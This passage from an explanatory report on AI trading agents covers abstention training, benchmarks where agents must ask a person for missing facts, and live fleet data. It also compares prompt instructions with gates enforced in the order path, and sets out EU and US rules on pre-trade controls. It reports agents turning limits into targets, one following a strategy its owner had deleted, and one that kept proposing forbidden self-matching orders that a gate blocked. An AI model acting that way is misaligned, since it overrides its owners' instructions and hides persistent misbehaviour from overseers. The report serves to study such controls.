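A market can therefore be familiar for holding but unfamiliar for buying. Even if the mentor has held its position on hundreds of similar mornings, the agent still has to ask before it buys. Over time, the average gap between the agent's rewards and the mentor's shrinks to zero, and so does the rate at which the agent asks.

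The similarity assumption has an exact form:

|μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′)| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

Here μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, a is what the mentor would do in the current situation s, a′ is what the mentor would do in another situation s′, and L is a constant. Whether a market satisfies this condition depends on what the agent measures. If it measures only prices, the morning of a withdrawal freeze can be at distance zero from an ordinary morning, in which case the agent does not ask the mentor.

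More inputs would help the agent notice the freeze, but they would also make more situations look new. For T decisions and n inputs, the upper bound on requests grows in proportion to T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Over a million decisions, that factor is about 32,000 with one input and about 420,000 with seven, the number that Luo and Duan's trader uses. An owner can't answer hundreds of thousands of questions, although the bound also contains constants that could raise or lower these figures, and a real agent might ask much less often.

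The mentor may also be wrong. The guarantee of Plaut and colleagues compares the agent with the mentor, so copying a mentor's mistake counts as success. The threshold rule shows how good a person has to be. Suppose a correct decision earns 1, a wrong one costs 3, and each question costs 0.4. If the person is right with probability h, asking is worth

h − 3(1 − h) − 0.4 = 4h − 3.4

Asking a person is better than abstaining only if that person is right more than 85% of the time. If the person is always right, the agent should ask unless its own chance of being right is above 90%. If the person is right 80% of the time, the agent should never ask, and should abstain whenever its own chance of being right is below 75%.

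### Training language models to abstain

Several recent papers use the threshold rule as a training reward for language models. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier attempts. TruthRL uses a fixed penalty for wrong answers, so the model learns only one level of caution. Explicit Risk Thresholding puts a randomly chosen threshold in each prompt and sets the penalty for wrong answers to match it.

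The second method works less well than the formula suggests, because the model learns little about the threshold directly from the size of the penalty. This is probably because the training algorithm, GRPO, usually rescales the rewards within each group of answers to the same question. If four answers are right and four are wrong, the rescaled rewards are +1 and −1 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty matters only when some answers in the group are abstentions. The 2026 paper's own method, RLEC, changes the thresholds on a schedule during training, and it produced a single model that answers more or less readily depending on the threshold in the prompt. With a similar model, a trading agent's owner could require 65% confidence for small trades and 90% for leveraged ones without retraining.

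Another method uses less compute and needs no reward. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) measures the probability a model assigns to the words of its own answers. This measure ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 73% to 86% of the time, even for a very small model. The method then trains the model to reply "I'm not sure" when the measure is low and to keep its own answer otherwise. *CalibraRL* (2026) uses a similar measure in reinforcement learning for questions about documents, and discourages both wrong answers and unnecessary abstention.

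These measures probably transfer poorly to trading. A language model has often seen the answer to a factual question many times in training, and its word probabilities partly reflect that, but it has never seen tomorrow's price. Once it has decided to buy five contracts, it may assign the words of the order a probability close to one, even if the reasons for the trade are weak. Rewards based on outcomes are more promising, but they need far more examples for trades than for factual questions, because a good trade often loses money by chance.

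The best evidence on agents that act comes from software work. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five necessary facts from each coding or database task, or made them vague. For example, one task asked about "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about the missing facts. The table shows the share of database tasks they completed in at least one of three attempts.

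| Model | Completed with all the facts | Completed when it had to ask | Missing facts found | Questions on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

Labs have since released stronger models, which may ask more often. Trinh and colleagues also showed that training helps. They rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for finding the missing facts without asking irrelevant questions. The trained model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between coding and database work.

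This kind of training might well have prevented the mistaken gift of February 2026, because the agent could have asked for the balance it was missing. Agents also have to explore to discover what information they lack. When Trinh and colleagues removed its access to the database, Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the missing facts instead of 61%. The experiment is less relevant to an unprecedented market, because somebody knew every missing fact in the experiment.

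### More accurate forecasts, lower returns

Training can also improve an agent's forecasts while making it a worse trader. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to forecast Bitcoin from daily prices, trading volume and technical indicators. The model labelled the next day as bullish, bearish or "consolidation" (little change). It first learned from past days with known labels, then through reinforcement learning that gave it 1 point for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one.

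The trained model was significantly more accurate than the original but earned less in a simulated trading account. Wang and colleagues, who built the Polymarket agent with separate trading filters, report that the most accurate version lost 14.8%.

*The Losing Winner* attributes its model's loss to a reward that ignored risk and the size of price changes. Suppose one model is right on six days out of ten, gaining 1% each time, and loses 3% on each of the other four. It loses about 6%. Another model is right on four days, gaining 3% each time, and loses 1% on each of the other six, so it makes about 6%. The first model still earns the higher reward. The experiment covers one small model and one asset, so luck may have contributed to the loss, but this reward would create the same problem for a larger model.

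The reward also gave the model no reason to hold back. A wrong answer scored zero points, which corresponds to a threshold of t = 0, so guessing was always at least as good as not answering. The consolidation label is a forecast that prices will barely move, not a hold action, so the model had no way to indicate that it could not judge the market.

Training on forecasts does not always hurt returns. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions and news headlines. The model matched or beat much larger models in accuracy and became much better calibrated, meaning that events it rated at 70% happened closer to 70% of the time. In a simulation of trading on Polymarket, its bets returned more than 10%. A calibrated probability is much more useful to a trader than a label, because the agent can compare it with the price of a contract.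 However, the return was only an estimate, and the training rewarded the model for its forecasts rather than for declining to trade.

### Ways the training can fail

An agent can learn never to trade. Suppose a correct trade earns 1 point, a wrong trade loses 3, and the agent is right only 60% of the time early in training. Trading then loses 0.6 points on average, while abstaining scores zero, so the agent may stop trading before it becomes accurate enough to benefit.

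One remedy is to require a minimum coverage. Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, build on an older method whose loss has roughly this form:

average loss on accepted cases + λ × max(0, φ* − φ)²

φ is the share of cases that the model accepts, and φ* is the required share. If the model must accept 30% of cases and accepts only 10%, the penalty is 0.04λ. On 18 standard datasets, none of them about trading agents, Rubi and Katz's learned abstention chose cases better than a rule that rejected the widest prediction intervals. But a fixed requirement could do harm in trading, because an agent with no edge in a given month should make no trades, and it would lose money if it had to make 30% of the possible ones.

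Penalizing each abstention is more flexible. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) does this for language models that answer questions and hold conversations. Leaving out a constant divisor, the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, λ for a wrong one, and 1 + λα for an abstention, where α is the target error rate. The model should therefore answer when its chance of being wrong is below α + 1/λ. With α = 0.1 and λ = 10, this threshold is 20%, and it approaches 10% as λ grows. The method adjusts its cutoff using simple approval or disapproval from the user, and its guarantee holds even if conditions keep changing.

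In Lee and colleagues' setting, abstaining gives no information about whether the answer would have been right. A trading agent, however, can skip a small purchase, watch the price and calculate what it would have earned. An overcautious agent can therefore discover its mistake without risking money. This works less well for large orders, which would have moved the price.

The agent may also learn only the simulator's danger signs. If every simulated crash starts with a wider spread, the agent may learn to stop when spreads widen and ignore everything else. It would then keep trading after an exchange froze withdrawals, as long as spreads looked normal. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) describes a comparable case, in which an agent trained on one version of a video game then played a changed version. It asked for help when its preference for its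 chosen action was unusually weak compared with its preferences in the original game. Asking improved its results, but it asked repeatedly only after it had already gone wrong. A leveraged trading agent that did the same might ask for help only after its position had been liquidated.

Varying the simulated crises should reduce this problem, because no single sign would then predict all of them. But the designer can include only crises that somebody has thought of.

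An agent can also learn to ask for help constantly, especially if questions are free. Trinh and colleagues' reward prevents this by combining the share of missing facts found (recall) with the share of questions on target (precision):

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five missing facts has 80% recall but only 8% precision, for a combined score of 14.5%. An agent that finds three of the five with three questions scores 75%. For trading, the designer would also have to decide what counts as a useful question. If the owner approves a trade unchanged, the question may have been unnecessary or a sensible check.

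### What researchers have tried on trading agents

Most of the training methods tested on trading reward something other than restraint. Luo and Duan and Rayment based rewards on profit and trading costs, using historical prices. An earlier experiment penalised a simulated market maker for holding a large inventory, and Jang and colleagues rewarded correct forecasts. None of these tests measured whether the agent abstained from trades it could not judge. The evidence for threshold rewards comes from question answering, the evidence for rewarding useful questions comes from software work, and the guarantees for pessimism and mentors are mathematical proofs. This work shows that training can change when a model answers or asks a question, but not that a trading agent would hold back in a market it had never encountered.

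Training in live markets would give more realistic feedback, but it is expensive. Wang and colleagues argue that it is infeasible on prediction markets, because every experimental trade spends real money and takes days to settle. They used fixed checks outside the language model instead. A designer who still wants to train the agent must rely mainly on recorded prices and simulations. A simulated disaster loses no real money, but it may look quite different from a real one.

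## Do instructions restrain an agent, or must the limit be built into the way orders are sent?

A designer who cannot rely on training can restrain an agent in two other ways. One is to instruct it in the prompt to keep positions small or stay out of markets it does not understand. The other is to build limits into the order path, the software between the agent's decision and the exchange, which can block an order whatever the agent's reasons for it. The designer can use both, but has to decide which risks to leave to the prompt.

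### The case for each

An instruction can refer to the reason for holding back. An owner might write "open no new positions while a major exchange is in trouble", and a language model that reads the news could apply this to an event nobody had listed in advance. A $2,000 cap on orders depends only on their size, so it allows a $1,500 purchase on the morning of a withdrawal freeze and blocks a $2,500 purchase on a calm day. Instructions are also easy to change and need no access to the broker's software.

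An instruction works only if it is still in the model's context and the model gives it enough weight and detects when it applies. Detection is most likely to fail in an unfamiliar market. Even following the rule perfectly may not help if the rule depends on the model's own bad estimates, as the expected-profit rule on Kalshi did.

A limit built into the way orders are sent does not depend on the model's judgement. *Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a design in which the agent can only propose orders. The user first grants a mandate that lists the permitted assets, limits order size, total exposure, leverage and daily activity, and sets an expiry date. A gate checks every proposal against the mandate and either forwards it to the broker or refuses it. If the mandate allows 2x leverage and the agent proposes 5x, the gate refuses the order, however good the agent's research is.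 If the broker does not reply to an order, the software marks it as unresolved and checks the broker's records before sending anything again, to avoid buying twice.

These gates block some good trades, and they take time. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, describes the engineering problem as building overrides that the model cannot bypass, without delaying orders too much. A delay of a few milliseconds doesn't matter for an agent that decides every 15 minutes, but it could leave a market maker's outdated quote open for someone else to accept.

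Many developers have not built limits that are enforced outside the model. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, examined 22 options-trading systems that could place orders and found such a limit in 10. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found no enforced loss limit outside the model in any of seven academic code releases. In its simulated market, hard limits and a fast route around the model stopped crashes that the agents had caused or made worse.

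### How wording changes an agent's behaviour

DX Research Group, a company that builds trading agents, has published the largest record of how agents respond to prompts and limits. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's first fleet, which traded real money in 3,505 accounts that users funded with ether. Copies of one Qwen model traded 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies based on jokes) for 21 days from 26 February 2026. Users could set five sliders, such as trading activity and trade size, and write a strategy in plain language, but could not choose individual trades. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees.

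The company revised the prompt 24 times before launch. In one version, the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" was in the eighth paragraph, and agents mentioned fees in 3% of their written reasoning. When the researchers moved the sentence to the first paragraph, the figure rose to 74%. At one stage, fees were the leading reason in 32.5% of decisions not to trade. That share fell below 10% after the researchers placed the fee next to the coins' typical daily price moves. The agents had held back because of the sentence's position in the prompt rather than market conditions.

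Numerical limits caused a different problem because the agents treated them as targets. To slow the agents down, the researchers instructed them to do nothing on at least a certain share of turns, which varied by activity setting. On the most active setting, the agents traded on 8.3% of turns, less often than on the middle setting (10.7%). When told to "allocate up to 33%", agents aimed for 33%, and some kept trading to get back to it. An owner who writes "never put more than 10% into one coin" may therefore get an agent that tries to put 10% into each.

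The final prompt worked much better. Agents with the activity slider at its lowest setting traded on 2.8% of turns, and those at the highest traded on 16.8%. The slider setting was itself an instruction, because the software turned it into text for the model to read. Barton and colleagues attribute the fleet's reliability to the system around the model, but that system includes the prompt, so their result does not show that enforced limits work and instructions don't.

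Separate software enforced a maximum trade size and a limit on how far the price could slip. The agents also had permission to swap coins but not to withdraw them. A similar block on withdrawals would have prevented the mistaken gift of February 2026, even if the agent was wrong about its balance.

### Five times leverage in every market

The second fleet traded perpetual futures on Hyperliquid. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) followed 500 to 599 user-created agents, roughly 100 of them active at a time, from 8 June to 15 August 2026. The agents took 231,638 turns and made 14,596 fills (completed orders or parts of orders). Most started with $10,000 of simulated money and traded at live prices. Real-money trading was limited to 5,035 fills for six users, with positions between $14 and $2,000.

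The simulation was more lenient than real trading. It filled orders at the current price with no slippage, left out the regular payments that holders of perpetual futures make to each other, and liquidated positions about twice as late as Hyperliquid would have. Even so, with a standard fee applied, the fleet had lost $217,000 by 26 July. In a four-day comparison in August, its agents made money on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary Hyperliquid traders.

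Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how much the price had been moving in the 24 hours before entry:

| Volatility before entry | Typical hourly move | Median leverage | Median position | Liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest sixth | 0.31% | 5.0 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| Second | 0.49% | 5.0 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| Third | 0.70% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
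| Fourth | 0.94% | 5.0 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| Fifth | 1.22% | 5.0 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| Highest sixth | 1.75% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

Median leverage was 5.0 in every group, and positions were somewhat larger in the more volatile markets. The liquidation rate rose from 0.7% in the calmest group to 4.3% in the most volatile, with most of the increase between the first and third groups. An agent would have had to cut its leverage from 5 to about 0.9 to face the same hourly swings in the most volatile markets as in the calmest.

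The agents were following their owners' instructions. Leverage rose with the owner's risk slider, and when an owner named a figure in the strategy text, the agent's leverage followed it closely (a rank correlation of 0.84). Momentum agents on the highest trading-frequency setting held about 11% of the positions but had 62% of the liquidations, while momentum agents on lower settings had none in 411 positions. So owners can set leverage through instructions, but the leverage they asked for was far too high for the markets where the agents used it. Barton and colleagues recommend that the order tool scale leverage to recent volatility, but they do not report a test of telling the agents to do so instead.

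Each agent was instructed to calculate its liquidation distance before opening a position, to make it consider the danger. For example, an agent that buys ether at $2,000 with five times leverage might write that a price fall of nearly 20% would liquidate its position. Agents stated this distance on only 45% of entries and chose the same position sizes whether or not they stated it. The platform liquidated 5.8% of positions for which the agent had stated the distance and 1.2% of the others.

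Barton and colleagues think that stating the distance was a sign of aggressive intent. That is plausible, but the comparison shows only a correlation. If momentum agents on the highest frequency setting were also the most likely to state the distance, the gap would appear even if the statement had no effect. The identical sizes are better evidence that the requirement failed. Randomly assigning agents to the two prompts would have settled the question.

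It was also hard to control which instructions agents followed. In the first fleet, agents usually followed the sliders when these conflicted with the owner's written strategy. In the second, agents often followed the written strategy instead, and traded far more often than the frequency slider allowed. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later.

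The best result for prompts came from one that urged restraint in general terms. It scored 0.52 points higher in the company's internal comparison, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.97, and agents that intervened less tended to score better. This fits the earlier finding that agents turn numbers into targets. But Barton and colleagues call the result provisional, which is reasonable because they had already retracted three findings, and groups of agents with identical prompts once finished about $3,500 apart.

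### A stop attached to the order

Barton and colleagues used the same record to test a mechanical limit. They calculated what would have happened if the software had attached a bracket, which closes a position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain, to each position the agents opened. The bracket would have improved the average result by 39 basis points per position, with an interval from 21 to 57, or about $20 on a $5,000 position.

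Roughly 60% of the improvement came from the 205 positions that the platform had liquidated. At five times leverage, a 2% fall costs a tenth of the money backing the position, while a liquidation costs nearly all of it. The bracket still helped by 17 basis points without the liquidated positions. One reason may be that the agents seldom kept their gains. About 43% of positions were up by at least 3% at some point in the first 24 hours, and nearly half of those closed at a loss.

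The bracket did not make the fleet profitable. Of the 16 exit rules tested, 11 clearly improved on the agents' own exits, but the best still lost an average of 9.5 basis points per position, with an interval from a loss of 25 to a gain of 8. Better exits cannot give a trade an edge if its entry had none. The improvement may also be smaller in real trading, where a stop becomes an ordinary sale once triggered and can fill well below the stop price.

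In live operation, some positions never got a stop. The software opened each position first and then sent the stop order separately. During one 48-hour period, a quota error left 24 of 35 new positions without a stop, and the system did not try again. Barton and colleagues want to replace the two steps with a single request, so that a position cannot open unless its stop is in place.

### A reminder against a gate

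The fleets changed too many things at once to compare prompts and limits cleanly. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran a small controlled comparison in *TradeGauntlet*. Two Claude models acted as market makers in 12-minute simulated sessions, with or without a one-sentence reminder about conduct, and with or without a gate on their orders. The only misconduct the monitoring rules detected was self-matching, in which a trader's new order fills against its own earlier quote.

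With neither safeguard, Claude Sonnet 5.5 traded with its own quotes in 10 of 30 sessions. The reminder cut this to 2 sessions, with no detectable loss of trading. The gate cut it to zero, but also reduced the amount that Sonnet both bought and sold by about 15%. Most of this reduction probably had nothing to do with self-matching. The gate rejected 63 orders because Sonnet was quoting at too many prices, and only 16 because they would have traded with Sonnet's own quotes. A gate that blocked only self-matching orders might have hardly reduced trading.

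Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely matched its own orders even without the reminder. Adding the reminder reduced its trading by roughly a fifth and brought no measurable benefit, although the same sentence had usefully restrained another model from the same company. The gate cut Sonnet's completed self-matches to zero, but Sonnet kept proposing the forbidden orders. An owner who looked only at completed trades would wrongly conclude that it had learned to stop proposing them.

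### The same forecasts under five trading rules

A designer can go further and take every decision except the forecast away from the model. The Polymarket agent of Wang and colleagues, called Raven-Agent, works this way. The model estimates a probability, and fixed code chooses the trades, sets their sizes and enforces limits on each trade, each event and total exposure. Further code closes positions with large losses and blocks new ones after a large fall in the account. The paper's appendix gives 95% confidence intervals for the replay of the agent's archived forecasts:

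| Trading rule | Trades | Return on money staked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast with an edge | 58 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| Same total, in proportion to the edge | 58 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 on every edge above five points | 48 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| Raven-Agent's filters, $10 each | 42 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
| Raven-Agent's filters, quarter Kelly | 42 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

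Returns ranged from −55.5% to +15.9%, which shows that the code that runs after the forecast can matter a great deal. The evidence that the filters work is much weaker. With $10 on each trade, they improved the return from −10.7% to −4.7%, but the intervals around those two returns overlap almost completely. The agent made a profit only when it combined the filters with bets sized by the quarter Kelly rule.

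No single trade explains that profit, since the return stays between 12.7% and 19.0% if any one trade is removed. But 42 trades is a very small sample, and the intervals were calculated as if the trades were independent. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the agent's candidates included several contracts on the same oil price, which would tend to win or lose together. The replay also held positions until they settled or until a fixed valuation date, so it did not test the rule that closes losing positions.

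Adding 90 trades from an earlier version of the agent gives a return of 5.9% at $10 per trade, with an interval from −4.5% to +16.1%. The earlier records contain only the trades the agent selected, so they cannot show whether the trades it rejected would have done worse.

Wang and colleagues also support their design by claiming that in Prediction Arena, the Kalshi contest in which six models lost money, the models frequently ignored the risk guidance in their prompts and only the hard-coded controls held. The original paper, by Zhang and colleagues, does not establish this. It describes the guidance, a cap of 15% of the account per market and a check that the agent could afford each trade, but does not measure how often the models followed it. It does report large bets in unfamiliar categories, including one that cost Grok 4.20 $928. The models could have ignored the guidance, or followed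 it and misjudged the odds, so the contest's losses are not evidence for the claim, though it may well be true.

### Good discipline and a losing strategy

Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, make the commercial case for enforced rules. They all work for Hygentra, which sells trading agents to retail investors and brokers, and they studied four of its agents. The agents closed 2,627 positions between 12 February and 27 August 2026, 483 with real orders and the rest with simulated money. For each position, the model chose the asset, direction, stop and profit target, and separate software carried out the entry and exit.

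| Agent's strategy | Positions | Average return | Win rate | Win rate needed to break even | Share of losses within stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 178 | +0.836% | 55.1% | 46.1% | 99.6% |
| Trend-following | 593 | +0.062% | 50.8% | 48.0% | 99.1% |
| Breakout | 349 | +0.028% | 42.7% | 41.7% | 98.1% |
| Momentum | 1,507 | −0.043% | 42.5% | 44.6% | 95.7% |

All four agents kept nearly all of their losses within the stops they had declared, and none widened its stops after losing. The losing agent kept to its stops least tightly of the four, although Naja and colleagues say it kept to them as tightly as the others. This hardly explains its losses, because its average return would have improved only to −0.023% if every losing trade had closed exactly at its stop. It lost money mainly because it won too seldom for the stops and targets it used. The differences in profit are uncertain,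 since even the gap between the best and worst agents was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for trades on the same day moving together.

The study is weaker evidence of the models' discipline than its title implies. The software executed the stops, so a high score mainly shows that the software worked. Hygentra also describes its limit of five open positions as enforced, yet the reversal agent exceeded it for 28 days and reached seven. A working check before each order would have blocked the sixth position.

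Between 13 and 25 August, the software executed no stops or profit targets because somebody had disabled them with a configuration flag while moving the system to new infrastructure. The fleet was already placing real orders, and Bitcoin rose by more than 7% on two separate days in that period. The agents happened to do well. Without the 30 positions that other processes closed during those days, the breakout agent's small total gain becomes a loss. When the software resumed, it recorded old stops at their declared prices, which may make some of those losses look smaller than they were.

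The models could not have prevented this, because they were still declaring a stop for every trade. As at Citigroup, a limit outside the trader's control had failed. The software could guard against this by refusing new positions whenever it cannot confirm that the stops are active.

### What a fixed limit can bound

A well-chosen limit can cap losses. Suppose an owner with $10,000 allows no borrowing or short sales and limits the agent's total positions to $6,000. If every asset the agent holds becomes worthless overnight, the owner loses at most $6,000. This holds however good or bad the model is, provided that the check enforcing the limit works.

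A stop limits losses less reliably than a cap on position size. With a 2% stop, a losing $2,000 position normally costs $40, but if the price drops by 30% between one trade and the next, it costs $600. Neither limit prevents a long series of small losses, so the owner also needs a rule that ends trading after, say, a total loss of $500. A cap on each position also doesn't limit the combined loss when several positions fail together. For example, Prediction Arena's 15% cap per market did not prevent Grok 4.20's sudden 9% loss on related bets.

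None of these limits measures whether the agent understands the trade. A 2% stop is more than six times the typical hourly move in the calmest markets of the Hyperliquid record, but only slightly larger than the typical move in the most volatile ones, where an ordinary hour could trigger it. Scaling the stop to volatility would fix that problem, but the agent can still misread a calm market.

On 20 March 2026, for example, Raven-Agent considered a contract that would pay out if oil did not reach $100 by the end of the month. The market price implied a 34.6% chance of a payout, while the agent estimated 82%. The agent reported that it had found little outside news and rated its confidence as medium. Based on the 47-point gap between the two estimates, the quarter Kelly formula produced a suggested bet of $1,812 from a $10,000 account. A $500 cap would have cut the bet by almost three quarters,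 even if the agent's estimate had been correct and well supported.

Software in the order path can try to estimate the danger of each order instead of applying a fixed limit. Barton and colleagues had a small language model read the orders the second fleet's agents had written. When it flagged the riskiest tenth, it caught 71 of the 205 positions that later ended in liquidation, compared with 57 for a method that used only ordinary data such as leverage. About eight of every nine flags were false alarms, and the researchers call this result provisional as well. Such a check could send doubtful orders to a person, but it again depends on a model's judgement, which fixed limits avoid.

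Limits on individual accounts also don't limit what many accounts do together. In the first fleet, agents sold a coin called POOPCOIN 438 times in one cascade, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales. The software checked each sale only against the limits of the account making it. Only the company that ran all the agents, or the exchange, could have limited the total.

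## What limits do financial rules require, and what do they miss?

Financial rules already require trading firms, brokers and exchanges to limit what automated traders can do, whether the orders come from a language model or a fixed-rule algorithm. Many of these limits are pre-trade controls, automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches the market. They compare the order with recent prices, normal order sizes and the account's existing position. These checks help catch software faults and typing mistakes, but they cannot detect when an agent has misunderstood the market.

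### One order and the checks it meets

Suppose a European trading firm's algorithm decides to buy 2,000 shares of a company at up to €50.10 each, just after the shares traded at €50. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, lists the checks the firm must apply. This binding regulation fills in the details of MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. The exchange applies further checks when the order arrives. RTS 6 lets each firm set its own limits, so the figures in the table are invented.

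| Check | What it compares | What happens if it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The share with a list of what this trader may trade | The firm's software blocks the order |
| Price collar | €50.10 with a permitted range of €47.50 to €52.50 | The software blocks or cancels the order |
| Maximum value | €100,200 with a cap of €500,000 | The software blocks the order |
| Maximum volume | 2,000 shares with a cap of 20,000 | The software blocks the order |
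| Position and credit limits | The firm's total holding after the purchase, €1.8 million, with a limit of €2 million | The software blocks the order |
| Message limit | 12 messages in the past second with a limit of 100 | The software stops sending messages |
| Execution throttle | 40 runs of the strategy with a limit of 200 | The software shuts down until a designated employee turns it back on |
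| Exchange's own controls | The order's price and size, and the firm's orders per second, with the exchange's limits | The exchange rejects the order |
| Trading halt | Recent price moves with the exchange's threshold | The exchange pauses trading for everyone |

The two size limits catch different mistakes. An order for 400,000 shares at €0.50 exceeds the volume cap but not the value cap, because it is worth only €200,000. The value cap catches an order for 2,000 shares at €400, which is worth €800,000 but is within the volume cap.

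The exchange's duties come from a companion regulation, RTS 7. Better Regulation's *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions* reproduces the part that requires exchanges to limit each member's orders per second and to have "mechanisms to manage volatility", usually trading halts. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* covers the exchange's own price collars and order size limits. The exchange can therefore still block a mistaken order that gets past the firm's software.

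A firm can send an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk management department must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it.

Once the order is in the market, both the responsible trader and an independent risk team must monitor it in real time, and alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them. The firm must also compare its records with those of exchanges and brokers, in real time where they supply the data that quickly. This comparison could have exposed a fault like Knight Capital's.

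RTS 6 also requires a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's open orders, including those of its clients. This is particularly useful to a market maker because cancellations count towards the message limit. A market maker withdrawing hundreds of quotes one at a time could reach that limit when it most needs to stop.

A kill switch doesn't close positions, so the firm needs a separate plan for managing them. RTS 6 also requires that the firm be able to shut down an algorithm "without creating disorderly trading conditions". This requirement implies that stopping can do harm, but RTS 6 does not explain how a large market maker could meet it if its competitors were withdrawing too.

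### What the law requires of firms and brokers

The main US rule is Rule 15c3-5, introduced in the SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), six months after the flash crash. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that give customers access, and the SEC accused Knight of breaking it. According to LegalFix's copy of the rule, a broker must reject any order that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital threshold. It must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with an inappropriate price or size, whether in a single order or across several in a short period.

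Other controls must keep out unauthorised users and block trades that a customer may not legally make. Surveillance staff must receive an immediate report of each completed trade. The broker must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the system complies.

The broker must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so customers cannot loosen them. The one exception is that a broker may let a customer that is itself a registered broker run some of the legal checks, but not the financial ones. The first broker remains responsible.

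Rule 15c3-5 does not define an appropriate threshold. It also covers only securities, so it probably does not apply to an agent that trades ether futures or weather contracts on Kalshi. SEC staff have explained the rule further, but the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) describes these explanations as staff views that the Commission has neither approved nor disapproved.

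RTS 6 also covers what a firm does before an algorithm starts trading. The firm must test that the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", that it continues to work in stressed markets, and that someone can switch it off where necessary. The firm must run these tests outside the live trading system. A person chosen by senior management must then authorise the launch.

Before launch, the firm must also limit the number of assets the algorithm can trade, the number of exchanges it can use, the price, value and number of its orders, and the size of its positions. The first two limits offer some protection against unfamiliar situations. If the firm has tested the algorithm on 20 large companies' shares on one exchange, it can prevent the algorithm from trading a small company's shares on another. But these limits don't help if one of the 20 shares starts to behave in a way it never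 has before.

The firm must also run stress tests each year. RTS 6 specifies two, one at twice the highest number of messages and the other at twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. These test whether the system can cope with heavy traffic, so an algorithm that sends bad orders could still pass if it handles the load without delay.

### Blocks, tests and AI in ESMA's guidance

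The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explained how it expects supervisors to apply these rules in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published on 26 February 2026. The briefing followed a 2024 review of pre-trade controls, which ESMA began because of the Nordic flash crash that coincided with Citigroup's mistaken sale in 2022. ESMA (2026) calls the briefing a "nonbinding convergence tool", meaning that it should help national supervisors apply the same standards. Firms don't have to follow it or explain why they haven't, but a firm that ignored it might find it harder to convince its supervisor that its controls were adequate.

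ESMA expects every firm that trades by algorithm to have hard blocks. Traders must not be able to override a block, even with a colleague's consent, unless the firm has first thoroughly reviewed the limit. They also must not be able to avoid the block by splitting an order into smaller pieces.

Soft blocks, which have lower thresholds than hard blocks, are optional but strongly recommended. ESMA suggests that overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details, and that repeated soft blocks should alert the staff who monitor trading.

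A soft block that requires re-entering an order makes a person check it again, but it does little to stop a language-model agent. The agent can produce the same details again in seconds, and if it misjudged the trade the first time, it will probably do so again. A soft block is useful against an agent only if a person or a separate program decides whether to override it.

When an algorithm splits a large order into small ones, ESMA expects firms to check the original order, each piece and the running total of the pieces. The last check should catch an algorithm stuck in a loop, as Knight's was. Firms should test their controls before using them, after a major change to the software behind them, and after any event suggesting they no longer work. They should also count how often each control triggers. If a price collar has never blocked an order, it may be too wide, and if it blocks dozens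 a day, staff may have stopped taking it seriously.

ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI. It notes that some firms use machine learning or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional software then turns into orders, often without human involvement. Firms should account for the risks of these signals when setting their limits. They should also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and their compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work.

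A model that keeps learning creates a further problem for testing. RTS 6 requires new tests after a substantial update, but a hundred small adjustments could change a model's behaviour as much as one large update without triggering a test. ESMA tells firms to manage this risk and considers it good practice to test again after retraining a model, but it does not say how much change is too much.

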